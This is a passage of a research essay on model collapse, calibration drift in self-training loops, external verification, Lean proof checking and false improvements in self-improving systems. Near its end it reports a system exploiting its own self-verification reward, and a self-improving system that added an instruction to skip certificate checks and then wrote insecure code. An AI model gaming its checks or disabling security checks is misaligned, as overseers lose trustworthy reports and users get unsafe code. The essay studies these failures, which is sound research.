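Accumulation limits the harm from synthetic data but doesn't make the data useful. Amin, Bie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning from Synthetic Data* that, in a similar problem, someone with one real batch would do better to use only that batch, because averaging in endless synthetic batches raises the squared error by 64%.

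### What counts as collapse

Some of the dispute over model collapse is about what the term means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, reviewed 28 papers by hand and found eight definitions. These include any rise in error caused by synthetic data, error that grows without limit, variance that goes to zero, and the loss of rare content. In one experiment, an image model's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw the same graph as evidence against collapse because the error had stopped growing. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) also notes that the field has no general definition.

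Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the most catastrophic predictions depend on unrealistic conditions, such as deleting all earlier data, but they take the threat to rare content seriously. Standard measurements can miss that threat. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (Zhang, Du and Luhan, 2026) studied loops that mix fresh real data with generated data, some of it randomly perturbed. In a test on pictures of clothing, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated pictures as bags after six rounds, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. Counting bags would not have revealed this decline.

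Whether a model collapses also depends on where its training data come from. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models that learn from one another. In its theory, a model can avoid collapse even if all its training data are synthetic, as long as the model supplying them learns only from stable sources.

### How little real data is enough

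Real data keep arriving on the web, but developers can't reliably separate them from generated text. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, worked out when an unsorted mixture is good enough. They fit a bell curve to an accumulating pool. In round $t$ a batch of $n_t$ samples arrives, a fraction $\alpha_t$ of them generated by the current curve and the rest real, which brings the pool to $N_{t+1}$ samples. The fitted curve converges to the true one if and only if

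$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} (1-\alpha_t)\,\frac{n_t}{N_{t+1}} = \infty$$

Each term is the share of the whole pool that consists of newly arrived real data. With batches of equal size, the second factor shrinks roughly as $1/t$. Any fixed fraction of real data, even 1%, is enough for the curve to reach the truth, because $0.01 \times (1 + \frac12 + \frac13 + \dots)$ grows without limit. The fraction can even fall to zero if it falls as slowly as $1/\ln(t+2)$. If it falls as $1/\sqrt t$, the sum is finite and the curve never reaches the truth. With no new real data, the error stays bounded but doesn't disappear.

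The guarantee concerns infinitely many rounds, and convergence can be too slow to be useful. When less than half of each batch is synthetic, halving the squared error takes about twice as much data, the same as with purely real data. When more than half is synthetic, it takes $2^{1/(2(1-\alpha))}$ times as much, where $\alpha$ is the synthetic fraction. That is 32 times at 90% synthetic and about $10^{15}$ times at 99%. The error can also rise before it falls. In a simulation that started with 20 real samples, it rose by 25% at 90% synthetic and by 62% at 99%.

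Turgeman and Tirer checked the pattern by repeatedly training an image model on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Image quality was always better than at the start when every round included some real data, although it eventually stopped improving if the synthetic share was large. It never improved without new real data.

Repeated training can do more harm when a model learns to sort examples into two classes. Amin and colleagues show that choosing the rule that best fits all the pooled data can stop making progress once more than half of the new labels come from earlier models. They also describe algorithms that keep improving with any amount of contamination, but they don't account for how much computation these algorithms need. The way a developer trains on a mix of real and model-generated data can therefore matter as much as the share that is real.

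### What the loop does to confidence

These results describe the distribution of a model's outputs but don't show how reliable its confidence is. Sumit and colleagues measured confidence directly in the five-round experiment on Qwen3-1.7B. In each round, the model answered the same 3,000 trivia questions, then made two training passes over its own answers. The team tested every version on 600 separate multiple-choice questions and repeated the experiment three times.

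Accuracy and AUROC barely changed, but confidence ended 4.9 points above accuracy. The entropy of the model's training answers fell by 60%, from 0.293 to 0.117 nats per token. Raw ECE rose by only 0.015, because the uncalibrated model already had little room to become more confident.

AUROC also didn't reflect damage among the answers users are most likely to trust. Accuracy on the most confident fifth of the questions, 120 in all, fell from 0.867 to 0.800, which raised the average number of mistakes from 16 to 24. AUROC gives no extra weight to the top of the ranking. Average precision, which does, fell from 0.782 to 0.741, and the drop was statistically significant in all three runs. The paper's title, *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, therefore slightly understates the harm, because changing the temperature can't remove the extra mistakes from the top group.

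Adjusting the temperature can correct the overall level of confidence, and Sumit and colleagues found a way to choose the temperature without new correct answers. They calibrate the starting model and record the average entropy of its predictions on a set of questions. After each round of training, they pick the temperature that restores that average. For the standard loop, this gives an ECE of 0.090, against 0.089 with a temperature fitted to the correct answers. In a larger model, Qwen3-8B, trained only on the correct answers that come with the trivia questions, keeping the original temperature gave an ECE of 0.247, and matching entropy lowered it to 0.057.

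The method still needs correct answers once, to calibrate the starting model, and it assumes that the model should be as uncertain after training as before. That assumption was reasonable here because accuracy hardly changed. Restoring the old entropy would leave the model underconfident if a loop raised accuracy from 57% to 70%, and overconfident if accuracy fell.

### Why the model sharpens

Training on one's own answers doesn't have to increase confidence. Let $p_\theta(y)$ be the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives answer $y$. Training on $y$ moves the weights in the direction $\nabla_\theta \ln p_\theta(y)$, which makes $y$ more probable. If the answers are exact samples from the model, the average direction is

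$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \ln p_\theta(y)\big] = \sum_y p_\theta(y)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(y)}{p_\theta(y)} = \nabla_\theta \sum_y p_\theta(y) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

Training a model on its own answers leaves its scores unchanged on average at the first step, because the probabilities always sum to 1. Suppose a model gives answer A 60% of the time and B 40%. Training on A raises A's score by an amount proportional to 0.4, and training on B lowers it by an amount proportional to 0.6. Since A comes up 60% of the time, the average change is $0.6\times0.4 - 0.4\times0.6 = 0$. Individual runs can still drift by chance, and the proof doesn't cover later steps, which use answers from a model that has already changed slightly.

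The standard loop breaks the condition in two ways. It generates answers with top-p sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach 95% of the probability. If the sampler picks token $k$ with probability $q_k$ while the model gives it $p_k$, training changes the token's score by an average amount proportional to $q_k - p_k$. When a token has a probability of 96%, the sampler always picks it, and training raises its probability further, with no samples of other tokens to offset the increase. The share of steps with a token at 95% or more rose from 73% at the start to 90% after five rounds, so the truncation became stronger as the model sharpened.

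The loop also trains the model on each answer twice, although the model gave only one answer to each question. This moves the model part of the way toward certainty in the answer it gave. In the extreme case, training would continue until the model had memorised its answers. If it had started with a 60% chance of answering A and a 40% chance of answering B on each of 100 questions, it would end up certain of A on about 60 and certain of B on about 40. Its average preference would still be about 60 to 40, but it would show no doubt on any single question.

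Sumit and colleagues removed these features one at a time. The standard loop kept 79.5% of its entropy per round. Turning off top-p sampling raised this to 85.6%, and fitting each answer once raised it to 94.4%. Fitting half of the answers twice, which takes as many steps as fitting all of them once, kept 88.1%, so part of the second gain came from training less. When they turned off top-p sampling and also fit each answer once, entropy stayed flat, at 0.292 nats in the first set of answers and 0.296 in the fifth. That result comes from a single run, but it agrees with the proof.

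This mechanism may also explain part of the earlier collapse results. Shumailov and colleagues generated text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations, so their models never learned from exact samples. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that error rose faster when they sampled at a temperature of 0.3, which favours likely tokens, than at 1.0. But exact sampling can't prevent collapse entirely, because the bell curve narrows even when every number is sampled exactly.

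A model's calibration on other tasks can change even when the entropy of its written answers stays stable. In the run where entropy stayed flat, the model's confidence on the multiple-choice test ended 7.3 points below its accuracy.

### What the remedies did

Overconfidence is the main target of one well-known remedy for collapse. Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025), in *ForTIFAI*, noticed that a fine-tuned model gives its own text higher probabilities than it gives unseen text. They use this as a sign of which tokens a model has nothing to learn from. Their truncated loss ignores any token whose probability is already above a threshold $\gamma$:

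$$\text{loss}(p) = \begin{cases} -\ln p & \text{if } p \le \gamma\\ 0 & \text{if } p > \gamma\end{cases}$$

They tested it on small Llama and Gemma models over six stages, adding some new human text each time while the synthetic share grew. With it, the models could train on more than 2.3 times as much synthetic data before their performance collapsed. The threshold has to be chosen carefully, because in a bell-curve version of the loop, a threshold of 0.85 greatly delayed the loss of variance, while 0.80 could make the variance grow without limit.

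Sumit and colleagues tried this loss and several other changes in their five-round loop. In the table, drift is average confidence minus accuracy, measured from a calibrated start, so a negative number means underconfidence. All rows after the first are averages of three runs.

| Training method | Drift | AUROC | Accuracy of the most confident fifth | ECE after matching entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
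| Starting model | – | 0.711 | 86.7% | – |
| Standard loop | +0.049 | 0.704 | 80.0% | 0.090 |
| Half of the answers, each fitted twice | −0.003 | 0.721 | 81.7% | 0.082 |
| Each answer fitted once | −0.017 | 0.727 | 84.4% | 0.080 |
| Truncated loss, threshold 0.9 | −0.019 | 0.714 | 83.1% | 0.088 |
| Bonus for high entropy | 0.000 | 0.715 | 83.1% | 0.083 |
| Focal loss | −0.132 | 0.742 | 90.8% | 0.094 |
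| Two exact samples per question | −0.069 | 0.742 | 88.3% | 0.089 |
| Half reference answers | −0.190 | 0.720 | 88.1% | 0.074 |

Accuracy over the whole test stayed between 56% and 57% in every row. The truncated loss, the entropy bonus and the single pass kept confidence close to accuracy, but none of them clearly improved the ranking of answers. Focal loss and training on two different samples per question improved the ranking by the same amount, but both made the model underconfident. Focal loss multiplies each token's loss by $(1-p)^\gamma$, where $\gamma$ now sets how strongly to discount tokens that the model already expects.

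Mixing in reference answers caused the most underconfidence, although adding real data is the standard defence against collapse. The model ended up right about 57% of the time with an average confidence of about 38%, and the entropy of its answers roughly tripled over four rounds. Reference answers often contradict the model's own, so training on them probably moves probability towards tokens that previously had little. Raw ECE still improved by 0.072, because any method that lowers the confidence of a badly overconfident model appears to help by that measure.

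Most of this underconfidence is a temperature error, which matching entropy corrects. With reference answers, ECE falls from 0.192 to 0.074. With focal loss, it falls from 0.147 to 0.094, which is reasonable and about the same as for the standard loop. Focal loss also gives better ranking, with an AUROC of 0.750 after the correction, compared with 0.699 for the standard loop. But focal loss also makes the model learn less from its answers, and three runs were too few to show that it did better than training less.

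The team compared the remedies on one small model with its reasoning turned off, using one test, and measured confidence from the letters of multiple-choice options. The differences are small, and the team did not correct for making many comparisons, so some may be due to chance. The loop also had no signal the model could learn from, such as a filter for correct answers. However, the zero-gradient proof applies to a model of any size.

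### Filtering by the model's own confidence

A developer could also choose which outputs to train on. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* reports that an outside verifier can prevent collapse, but many developers would like the model to filter its own outputs. Results appear to conflict on whether that is safe.

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training*, prove that in their setting errors grow exponentially without enough real data, but that a model can prevent this by filtering its outputs by its own confidence, even when all the training data are synthetic. Qiao and colleagues prove that selection can also cause collapse. In their theory, each round keeps the samples closest to a fixed target, and the variance goes to zero even though data accumulate. Their filter isn't the model's confidence,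 because they had in mind institutions such as hospitals, which can check synthetic data only against their own incomplete records.

The bell curve narrows in the same way if a filter keeps only the samples that are most probable under the current curve. Suppose each round draws a large batch and keeps the half closest to the current mean. That half has 14% of the batch's variance. If the kept samples replace the old data, 0.3% of the original variance is left after three rounds. If they are added to the old data, variance falls roughly as $t^{-0.86}$, where $t$ is the number of rounds, and about 2% is left after 100 rounds. Without the filter, adding each batch to the old data would have preserved almost all of the variance.

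Filtering does this damage because it pushes in the same direction every round. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) compares two ways of repeatedly estimating a mean that have the same expected squared error after one round. The first has purely random error, while the second uses twice as many samples but always adds a small bias. After ten rounds, the biased method's expected squared error is 5.5 times as large, because the biases add up while random errors partly cancel.

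The two theorems are compatible, partly because they concern different kinds of collapse. Fu and colleagues put a limit on the model's error. In Qiao and colleagues' theory, the error also stays finite because the mean settles on the target, but all the variety disappears. A filter can therefore keep a model's outputs from degrading into nonsense while making them more and more alike.

Neither theorem addresses calibration, but Sumit and colleagues tested it in one run. In each round, they trained the model on the more confident half of its answers. Its confidence ended 4.6 points above its accuracy, while training on a random half left it 0.3 points below. Accuracy was almost the same (56.2% against 56.4%), and so was AUROC (0.725 against 0.721).

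The five-round test was run only once, so it is weak evidence, and its filter differed from the one that Fu and colleagues analysed. According to Sumit and colleagues, the filter in that analysis uses the original model as a fixed judge and compares several answers to the same question. In the five-round test, the judge was the latest model, which had already become more confident, and it compared answers to different questions. This favours easy questions and low-entropy answers, and training on them again sharpens the model further. A fixed judge doesn't become more confident from round to round, but it keeps any misconceptions it started with.

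## Checks from outside the model, and how good they must be

A third view, besides the cases for and against self-revision, is that the source of the check determines whether the model's certainty is justified. It is justified if something that doesn't share the model's beliefs had a real chance to reject the answer.

Han, Zhang and Yang (2026) argue in *Cognitive Mapping of Learning by Thinking Mechanisms in Large Language Models* that a closed loop, in which one model both produces the answers and monitors them, is reliable only when it is coupled to outside signals. They contrast this loop with people who learn by thinking, who keep testing their ideas against perception and other people. The paper is theoretical and reports no new experiments. Its central claim is slightly too strong, because voting and early training on intrinsic rewards do raise accuracy on some tests, although researchers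 needed an answer key to find that out.

### What makes a check outside

An outside check can reject an answer for reasons that don't depend on what the model believes. Suppose a check passes a fraction $t$ of right answers and a fraction $u$ of wrong ones. If it is fully outside, these rates are the same at every level $c$ of the model's confidence:

$$P(\text{pass}\mid\text{right},c)=t, \qquad P(\text{pass}\mid\text{wrong},c)=u$$

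A model reviewing its own work tends to break the second condition, because it is most likely to approve a wrong answer when its confidence in that answer is highest. Suppose a model gives 100 confident answers and 80 are right. An outside check that passes 95% of right answers ($t$) and 5% of wrong ones ($u$) would pass 76 right answers and one wrong one. A checker with the same misconceptions that caused 15 of the 20 mistakes would pass about 15 wrong answers along with the 76 right ones, so about one in six of the answers it passed would be wrong.

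Independence from the model does not by itself make a check useful. A coin toss ignores the model's beliefs, but it passes right and wrong answers equally often. An outside check also does not need to bring in new observations. A pocket calculator takes no measurements, but it can still catch a multiplication error.

The table ranks common checks by how hard it usually is for a wrong answer to pass.

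| Check | What decides the verdict | How a wrong answer can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Fixed rules of logic | The formal statement differs from the intended one, or the checker has a bug |
| Program run | What the code does on chosen inputs | The tests miss the inputs on which it fails |
| Measurement | The physical world | Noise, a faulty instrument or the wrong quantity |
| Resolved forecast | Later events | A bad forecast comes true by luck |
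| Human review | A person's knowledge and attention | The reviewer lacks time or expertise, or trusts the model's explanation |
| Another model | Different weights, similar training text | Both models learned the same error |
| The same model | The beliefs that produced the answer | The model repeats its mistake or favours its own text |

The order can change in particular cases. An expert working carefully in her own field may be a better check than a noisy measurement, and a thorough set of tests is better than a proof of the wrong statement.

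No check is more independent of the model than future events, but forecasts rank below measurements because each outcome provides so little evidence. Suppose one forecaster's 90% predictions come true 90% of the time and another's only 75% of the time. Each time a predicted event happens, the odds that the forecaster is the better one rise by a factor of just 1.2 (0.9 divided by 0.75). It takes about 40 resolved forecasts, on average, to reach odds of 19 to 1 that a forecaster is the better one.

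Yang and colleagues also sort training rewards by what grounds them. They note that even automatic rewards depend on people, who write the rules, reference answers and test environments but don't judge each new answer. They add that evaluators may need a model's help once tasks approach or exceed expert difficulty. Human review then becomes less independent on the questions where the model's own judgment is hardest to trust.

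Some outside checks take very little computation. He et al., who traced the collapse of intrinsic rewards, describe LADDER, a method that trains models to solve integrals. Finding a formula for an integral can be hard, but a computer can test a proposed formula by evaluating it numerically at a few points. Absolute Zero has a model invent its own programming tasks and uses the result of running the code as the reward. R-Zero, by contrast, relies on the model's majority answer, so nothing outside the model can correct a mistake that most of its answers share.

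### What a pass is worth

The formula for the accuracy of approved answers is easier to use here as odds, where $a$ is again the share of candidates that are right before the check:

$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{pass})}=\frac{a}{1-a}\times\frac{t}{u}$$

With $t$ at 95% and $u$ at 5%, a pass multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 19. How confident we should then be depends on the starting odds. If 30% of 1,000 candidates are right, 285 right answers and 35 wrong ones pass, so a passed answer is right 89% of the time. If only 0.1% are right, about one right answer and 50 wrong ones pass, so a passed answer is right less than 2% of the time.

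The table shows the chance that a passed answer is right for three false-accept rates, with $t$ at 95% throughout.

| Candidates that are right | 5% of wrong answers pass | 0.1% pass | 0.001% pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 89% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 68% | 99.1% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 16% | 91% | 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.9% | 49% | 99.0% |

Accepting more of the right answers barely helps on hard problems. Raising $t$ from 95% to 100% moves the worst figure in the table from 1.9% to 2.0%. The loop can try again after a false rejection, but a false acceptance ends the search with a wrong answer. If only one candidate in 1,000 is right, a developer who wants 95% of accepted answers to be right needs a verifier that accepts no more than about one in 20,000 wrong answers.

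Even the strongest AI systems fail at most of the research mathematics problems they attempt. In early October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solve 372 open problems. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reports that the AI solved under 10% of the problems it was given, so it must have worked on more than 3,720. If it had submitted one wrong proof for each problem it couldn't solve, a checker with a 5% false-accept rate would have passed at least 167 of them.

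Repeated attempts make it more likely that a check will accept a wrong answer. If the model can't solve a problem, every candidate is wrong, and a check with a 5% false-accept rate has a 99.4% chance of passing at least one of 100 different candidates. Keeping that chance to 1% over 10,000 attempts requires a false-accept rate of about one in a million.

Combining several checks can reduce the rate at which incorrect candidates pass, as long as the checks make different mistakes. Suppose a candidate has a one-in-1,000 chance of being correct, and each verifier accepts 95% of correct candidates and 5% of incorrect ones. Passing two independent verifiers raises that chance to 27%, and passing three raises it to 87%. If the errors of two verifiers have a correlation of 0.3, passing both raises it to only about 5%.

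### Proofs that a machine can check

Proof checkers come closest to the low false-accept rates that a long search needs. Lean, the best-known one, is a programming language in which people or models write mathematical statements and their proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier steps. The author's confidence doesn't affect the result. Unless the kernel has a bug, it rejects every wrong proof, no matter how many are submitted.

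*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert et al., 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that learned from its own proof attempts. It practised on millions of problems that a model had translated into Lean. AlphaProof searched for proofs, Lean checked them, and training made the successful steps more likely. Even a bad translation could be useful practice, because Lean could still check a proof of the translated statement. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems after people had translated them by hand. The model learned from its own attempts, as in the closed loops, but its reward depended on Lean's check and not on whether it agreed with itself.

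In October 2026 a search of this kind settled a question at the centre of complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. The problem called 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true or false for each of $n$ variables satisfies a list of conditions, where each condition offers three alternatives, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". Trying every combination takes $2^n$ steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, held that there is a fixed $c>0$ for which every algorithm needs time $2^{cn}$. OpenAI's model found an algorithm that takes, apart from a smaller factor,

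$$2^{O\left(n\,\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

The exponent divided by $n$ shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, so no fixed $c$ works and the hypothesis is false. OpenAI released a Lean proof with the paper.

Two days after the announcement, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that he had not verified the proof, but that it was "safe to assume now" that the hypothesis had been refuted. A reader can reasonably be that confident in an unread proof if the check is good enough. Fortnow also had other evidence, because Anthropic had released its own proof, and Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had written versions that were easier for people to follow.

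The same thing happened a month earlier with the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. A group of 10,000 AI agents at OpenAI showed that solutions can "blow up", which settled one of the Millennium Prize Problems. Quanta Magazine reported that a formal check in Lean gave mathematicians confidence in the result.

### Whether the formal statement says what was meant

A proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the question people wanted answered. A person still has to read the statement and judge that. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), a company's commentary on an earlier set of OpenAI proofs, describes this kind of checking as moving trust from the model to Lean's kernel. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that its system generated the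 arguments for those proofs, while staff helped write them in Lean and took responsibility for their correctness.

Small details can change a statement's meaning. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if the numbers are declared as natural numbers, which can't be negative. A claim about differences may then be easy to prove but have little to do with the original problem. If a statement's assumptions contradict each other, Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion from them.

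Such flaws often make a statement easier to prove, so search makes them more common among the proved statements than among those attempted. Suppose the kernel makes no mistakes, 10 of 1,000 formal statements have a flaw that makes them easy, and a system proves all 10 but only 10% of the 990 sound ones. Then about 9% of its certified results are for flawed statements. If it proves only 1% of the sound ones, that share rises to about half.

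For the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an outside researcher, Szeider, compared the Lean statement with the paper's result within a day. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, he found that the Lean statement correctly expresses the intended result, but with a weaker bound than the paper's. The weaker bound is still enough to refute the hypothesis. The machine check doesn't cover the paper's stronger bound, which depends on the written proof.

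Szeider also worked out how large an input must be before the new algorithm saves time. The version that achieves the paper's main bound tries every possibility on any input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could hold. The theorem concerns what happens as inputs grow without limit, so the certificate does not mean that 3-SAT software will get faster, even though every step of the proof is right.

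Guarantees about software are limited in the same way. A proof that a program can't crash on any input of up to 1,000 bytes is stronger than any practical number of tests, because it covers every such input. But it doesn't cover longer inputs or show that the program's output is correct, so it shouldn't increase confidence about either.

### Training against an imperfect verifier

Most questions have no proof checker, so developers use verifiers that are sometimes wrong. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* analyses what happens when a model generates data, a verifier filters them and the model retrains on what is left, again and again. The theory uses linear regression, where the model estimates a list of coefficients $\theta^\star$. The verifier has its own rough idea of the coefficients, centred on $\theta_c$, and passes a data point $(x,y)$ if

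$$|y-x^\top\theta_c|\le r\lVert x\rVert+\sigma_c$$

A smaller $r$ makes the verifier stricter, and $\sigma_c$ allows for noise. The verifier's bias is the distance between $\theta_c$ and the truth.

One round of filtering reduces random error by removing generated data that are far from what the verifier accepts as plausible, but it also pulls the estimate towards the verifier's beliefs. The first round therefore helps if the verifier is accurate enough and enough data pass. Over many rounds, if the amount of verified data keeps growing, the estimate converges to $\theta_c$. A stricter verifier speeds up convergence but does not change the limit.

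A one-number version shows why early gains can reverse. Suppose the true value is 10, the verifier's estimate is 10.5 and the model starts at 7. If each round closes 30% of the distance to 10.5, the model's error falls from 3 to 0.09 after five rounds, then grows towards 0.5 as the model passes 10 and approaches 10.5. A developer who watched only the first five rounds would expect more training to help. A model that started at 10.2 would get worse from the first round, because it was already closer to the true value than the verifier was.

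Experiments on small models agree with the theory. An image generator trained on only 500 handwritten digits was retrained for 40 rounds on the 10% of its pictures that a verifier scored as most realistic. On a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better, it reached 21.2, close to the 17.6 of a generator trained on 60,000 real images. With weaker verifiers, the gains levelled off early or turned into losses. The strongest verifier had been trained on the 60,000 real images, so it passed on information that was missing from the generator's original 500 images.

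In a test on news summaries, SmolLM2-135M, a very small language model, improved for several rounds and then levelled off, while training without a filter gave no clear gain. The verifier picked the summaries that shared the most words with human-written ones, so it was close to an answer key for word overlap. A summary can share many words with a good one and still get a fact wrong. These experiments are too small to show how soon a frontier model's gains would stop, but at any scale, a developer couldn't find the verifier's bias by having it pass more answers.

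### A model that checks its own arithmetic

Countdown puzzles give a set of numbers and a target to reach by arithmetic. With 3, 7 and 25 and a target of 46, one solution is 3 × 7 + 25. A solution can take many attempts to find but only one short calculation to check. He and colleagues used 4,000 such puzzles to train two small open models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base. Each model wrote solutions, judged in a separate step whether each was correct, and received its own verdict as the reward. The team compared this self-judged reward with an entropy reward and with rewards from a program that evaluates the expression.

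Both models were more accurate with self-verification than with the entropy reward on 1,000 other puzzles. Around step 200, the models' verdicts agreed less often with the true result, which the team attributes to the model exploiting its own checker. Agreement then recovered and settled above 50%, while the share of solutions that were actually correct kept rising.

Matching the truth more than 50% of the time is a weak standard, because a checker that approves everything is right whenever the model is. Such a checker would meet the standard once the model solves most of the puzzles. The gain over the entropy reward is better evidence that the verdicts carried information. To measure how much information they carried, the team would have to report the false-accept rate $u$ separately.

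Self-verification is a closed loop because no signal comes from outside the model, though it is a better internal check than certainty or agreement. He et al. classify it as an external reward because it relies on checking being easier than solving, which goes too far. The rules of arithmetic don't depend on the model's beliefs, but nothing forces the model to apply them. If it does the sum step by step, its verdict is close to a calculator's. If it approves a plausible expression without working it out, the check is no more independent than any other self-review.

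Other results from the same experiment support this reading. The smaller base model learned with only one of two differently worded checking prompts. An instruction-tuned version worked with both, starting above 60% accuracy and rising to over 80%. A calculator's result would not depend on how the request was worded, and for Countdown, a few lines of code to check the answers would remove the problem. It is still unclear how well self-verification works on tasks for which nobody can write such code, and results on these puzzles can't settle it.

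### How a check wears out

Unlike a proof checker, a benchmark becomes less reliable the more attempts it is used to judge. It is a finite sample of the tasks that matter, and a loop that keeps selecting for higher scores can improve on that sample alone. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) study systems that propose changes to themselves and keep the ones that score better on a fixed test. They trace false improvements to three causes.

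One cause of false improvements is selecting the best result from several attempts. Suppose eight changes have no real effect on accuracy, each alters the result on 10% of 2,000 test questions, and chance affects each change independently. The best of the eight will still appear to gain about one percentage point on average. Another cause is repeated testing, since a significance test with a 5% false-positive rate will produce about ten false improvements among 200 useless changes. Both problems would occur even if each test used new questions.

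Reusing the same questions adds a third problem. Each verdict reveals something about the test, so later proposals can fit its peculiarities, and ordinary statistics assume that a candidate was chosen without any knowledge of the test. Sun and colleagues' method, REUSE, limits this by telling the system only which change it accepted, if any, and never the scores. The method then counts every history of verdicts that could have led to the present one. With an overall error budget $\alpha$ and $K$ candidates per round, a comparison in round $t$ after $p$ accepted changes gets the share

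$$\delta_{t,p}=\frac{\alpha}{t(t+1)\,(p+1)(p+2)\,\binom{t-1}{p}\,K^{p+1}}$$

In this formula, $t$ is the round number. If the test questions are a fair sample and the system learns nothing else about them, then with probability at least $1-\alpha$, every accepted change is a real improvement. But the evidence needed to accept a change has to get stronger over time. With $\alpha$ at 5%, eight candidates and 2,000 questions, a change that alters 10% of the results must produce a true gain of about 2.7 points to be detected reliably in the first round. By round 100, after three accepted changes, the required gain is about 6 points. Using 10,000 questions would reduce it to 2.7.

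The team tested this on a system that predicts forest types from map data. In each of 200 rounds, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, proposed up to eight changes. The table gives results from 30 runs with 2,000 test questions. The team measured real gains on 50,000 separate examples and counted an accepted change as false if it brought no gain on those examples.

| Rule for accepting a change | Accepted per run | False, all runs | Real gain (points) | Gain overstated by (points) |
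|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score of the eight | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 | 0.43 |
| Population-based search ("Elite") | 14.3 | 89 | 6.72 | 0.47 |
| 5% significance test each time | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 | 0.31 |
| 5% split equally over 1,600 comparisons | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 | 0.21 |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 | 0.05 |

Up to 20.7% of accepted changes were false improvements that had not helped. Yet taking the best score led to the same final gain as REUSE, so here the false improvements mainly distorted the record of progress. The system had improved, but by less than its test score suggested.

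The experiment also doesn't establish that fitting to the test caused much of the trouble. The equal split doesn't correct for such fitting, and it produced no false improvements either. With 10,000 questions, it gained 6.90 points, compared with 7.19 for REUSE. A stronger model that could see individual test results might exploit them far more than this small one did. Testing that would require a separate experiment, because this task was simple and the proposals were limited to one kind of program.

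Holding back scores doesn't help if the test itself rewards the wrong thing. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* that a system's acceptance scores can rise while its correctness by outside measures falls. A system able to revise its own criteria, they add, can score higher just by changing what those criteria measure. They describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno in which some benchmark tasks used websites with self-signed security certificates, which software normally rejects because nobody else has vouched for the site. The part of the system that improves the others added a permanent instruction to skip the certificate check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark.

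## Acting on inflated confidence, and repairing it

Outside checks take time and money, so people often use a model's own confidence to decide which answers to check. If a self-revision loop has inflated that confidence, they skip the answers that most need checking.

### When to skip a review

Suppose a company uses an AI system to write software patches. A human review of one patch costs 1 unit and catches any failure, while accepting a patch that fails costs 10. If a patch works with probability $p$, accepting it unreviewed costs $10(1-p)$ on average. Skipping the review is cheaper when

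$$10(1-p) < 1, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p > 0.9$$

Suppose the model reports 92% confidence in each of 100 patches, but only 35 of them work. The company expects eight failures at a cost of 80, which is less than the 100 it would pay to review every patch, so it accepts them all without review. But 65 patches fail, at a cost of 650. Trusting the model has cost the company 550 more than reviewing every patch would have, or 5.5 per patch.

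Both percentages come from Kaddour and colleagues, but pairing them exaggerates the typical error. GPT-5.2-Codex solved 35% of its tasks, and its average estimate after review was 73%. The 92% was an estimate from an ordinary review of a single patch that failed. For that patch, agents estimated 72% before the work began and 78% partway through, and a reviewer told to look for bugs estimated 85%. With a threshold of 90%, the patch would have been accepted only after the ordinary review.

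Gemini 3 Pro comes closer to the example. Many of its estimates were near 100%, but only about 20% of those tasks succeeded. Accepting those patches without review would lose about 8 units per patch on average.

At these prices, overconfidence can cost much more than underconfidence. A needless review wastes at most 1 unit, while accepting a patch that is certain to fail costs 9 units more than reviewing it. The agents erred mostly toward overconfidence. Across all three models and all methods, 62% of estimates for failed tasks were at least 70%, while only 11% of estimates for successful tasks were below 30%.

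A self-revision loop can change many decisions by adding a few points of confidence. If a model's confidence rises from 88% to 93% but only 80% of its patches work, the company stops reviewing them and the cost per patch doubles from 1 to 2.

### How people use stated confidence

Most users don't calculate a threshold. Jingshu Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust, Reliance, and Decision Efficacy*, tested how people use advice that comes with a confidence score. Miscalibrated scores made people rely on the advice at the wrong times and lowered the quality of their decisions. People found the miscalibration hard to notice. Telling them how well calibrated the system was helped, but they then relied on the advice too little, and their decisions didn't improve.

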